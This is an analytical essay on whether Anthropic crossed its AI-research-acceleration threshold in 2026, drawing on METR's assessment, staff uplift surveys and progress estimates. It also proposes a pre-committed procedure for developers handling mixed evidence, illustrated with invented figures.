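Anthropic met the acceleration test without showing that its models could replace its staff. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Anthropic didn't think the model was close to doing its researchers' and engineers' work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". If replacement had been the only test, Anthropic would not have met it in 2026.

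This is good evidence that a replacement threshold is met too late to warn of faster progress. It is weaker evidence that an uplift threshold would have given a reliable warning, because the threshold Anthropic met was for progress, and nobody had measured uplift in a trial.

The staff surveys suggest that uplift could have served as an early signal. In March, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, or 2.7-fold after a correction for overestimates. Either figure would have crossed a threshold of 2 about eight months before the November filing. But the signal could also have come too early. Heavy users had already reported a median uplift of 2 in November 2025, and METR believes factors other than AI explained much of the acceleration at that time.

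The reliability of a warning based on uplift also depends on how accurately uplift is converted into overall progress. Kwa guessed in July that progress would double in speed when researchers' uplift was around 3.5. Redwood Research's constants put the required uplift at 5.3, and Anthropic's estimate was 40. The uncorrected March poll suggested that a doubling had already begun if Kwa's figure was used, but was far away if Anthropic's was. A developer that sets an uplift threshold to warn of faster progress should publish the conversion it uses and revise it once both uplift and the overall speedup have been measured.

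### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

On 6 November, four days before the filing, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Cotra argued that progress was about twice as fast as before, as METR had found, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. If both are true, Anthropic had already observed a doubling due largely to automated research and did not need to forecast one.

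The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's policy uses a more demanding baseline than METR did, which is the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. METR acknowledges that its comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's best earlier pace was just 10% faster than its pace in that period, the main estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. The estimate might also need to be raised, because AI was already helping with research by 2025.

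The policy also compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect *now* without significant AI contributions. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. Progress is then only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the ratio would be only 1.9, so a doubling on this comparison requires a true acceleration of at least 2.

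AI's share may be lower than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50%. The reasoning starts from the formula that Redwood Research uses:

progress in software = labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments too. If that compute also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI labour is only part of the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. With an AI share of 45%, progress in the earlier example would be only about 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

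One could reply that the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI caused that part of the acceleration too. Anthropic's policy doesn't settle how to count this part. The cause hardly matters for governments trying to keep up, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. Tadepalli argues that if compute plays a large role, that favours regulations restricting compute.

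A further reason for caution is that AECI covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities overall, including work that requires judgement.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October. Cotra's reading could be right, particularly if the redacted evidence is as strong as METR's conclusions suggest. But Anthropic's determination did not depend on an observed doubling, so the filing doesn't confirm that reading. The uncertainty favors acting over waiting, because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. It remains unclear whether Anthropic should have acted in July or October instead of November.

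### A procedure for mixed evidence

Anthropic's difficulties suggest five decisions that a developer should make before it sees any results.

A developer should state separately what it believes about autonomy, uplift and progress, with a number, a baseline and a date for each. "The risk from automated research is low" combines several claims, and METR could agree with it while doubting whether the company was below its threshold. METR similarly asked two separate questions about acceleration for Claude Opus 5.5.

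**Developers should say what would overturn each claim.** In August, Anthropic claimed that the acceleration was below 2. It could have said in advance that it would withdraw the claim if the plausible range for any main indicator included 2. Given the private figure of 1.97, it would then have had to report that it could not rule out the threshold.

**Developers should leave a margin for error.** A developer should claim to be below a threshold only if the whole range of plausible estimates is below it, including those from other reasonable analyses. If estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a developer can't claim to be below a threshold of 2 once its estimate passes 1.33. The margin also has to allow for estimates going out of date. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR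 estimated 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Redwood Research uses in its conversion, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

A wide margin will produce false alarms. The developer can limit their burden by requiring inexpensive safeguards, such as extra reporting and tests of human review, when it can't rule out a crossing. It can reserve a halt or delay for when the whole range is above the threshold, or when a delay would be hard to reverse.

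The developer should name the person who decides, and that person should not be responsible for the release date. An outside evaluator with the unredacted evidence should give a separate verdict on each claim and report any disagreement within its own team. The developer should not be able to edit these verdicts. In its work with Anthropic, METR controlled its conclusions and took no payment, but Anthropic controlled what evidence METR could publish. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer can reduce that pressure by guaranteeing access for several assessments in advance. If the evaluator's verdict differs from the developer's, the stricter one should apply until new evidence arrives.

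Before it knows the results, the developer should write down how it will respond to each possible combination, including split results.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Uplift crossed, progress and autonomy not | Apply the uplift safeguards, and measure progress again once staff have the next model |
| Uplift and progress crossed, autonomy not | Also inform governments of the pace, and finish the autonomy safeguards before the next large training run |
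| Progress crossed, uplift and autonomy not | Check whether hiring or compute explains it, and treat the pace as dangerous in the meantime |
| Autonomy crossed, uplift and progress not | Restrict what the model can do unsupervised, and check whether a compute shortage is hiding its effect |

Anthropic's situation in November was closest to the second row, although the progress threshold was only expected to be crossed and the evidence of uplift came only from surveys and records.

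### The procedure on invented figures

Suppose a laboratory is about to give its staff a new model and makes three claims. The first is that the model can't do 90% of any research team's tasks alone. The second is that the output of the laboratory's researchers is worth less than twice what it would be with 2024 tools. The third is that capabilities are improving less than twice as fast as in the fastest extended period without much help from AI. This third claim must also hold for what the laboratory expects from its next model.

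To test autonomy, the laboratory gives the model 20 recent tasks from each team. The model does best on tasks from the team that maintains the training code, completing 13 of the 20. For uplift, researchers in earlier trials were 1.8 times as productive with previous models as with 2024 tools. In a new trial, this model multiplies productivity by a further 1.5, for a total of 2.7. For progress, the laboratory's capability index is rising by 13 points a year, compared with 10 in the baseline period.

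| Claim | Estimate | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy below 90% | 65% for the most automated team | 43% to 82% | Stands |
| Uplift below 2 | 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.4 | Overturned |
| Progress below 2 now | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 | Stands |
| Progress below 2 with the next model | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 | The laboratory can't rule out a crossing |

The last row shows the laboratory's forecast that its next model will multiply uplift by another 1.5, to about 4. With Redwood Research's constants, that gives a pace of about 1.8. The same constants give a pace of 1.5 for today's uplift of 2.7, somewhat above the measured 1.3. The difference could be measurement error, or uplift could take time to affect the measured pace, because staff developed most of the models in the index before they had this much help.

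The laboratory's safety officer considers progress below the threshold, since even the forecast's central estimate is less than 2. The outside evaluator disagrees because the range extends to 2.2. Under the rule they agreed on beforehand, the evaluator's stricter verdict applies, so the laboratory follows the second row of the response table. It tests its reviewers with planted flaws, reserves compute for safety research, reports its pace to the government and finishes the autonomy safeguards before its next large training run. It doesn't have to halt, because only the uplift range is entirely above its threshold.

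Three months after staff get the next model, the laboratory repeats the measurements. If progress has reached only 1.4, with a range of 1.2 to 1.7, and the new forecast is also entirely below 2, it can drop the measures that depended on progress but must keep the uplift safeguards. It must also lower its estimate of how much progress a given uplift produces, because researchers would have become about four times as productive while the pace increased much less than expected.
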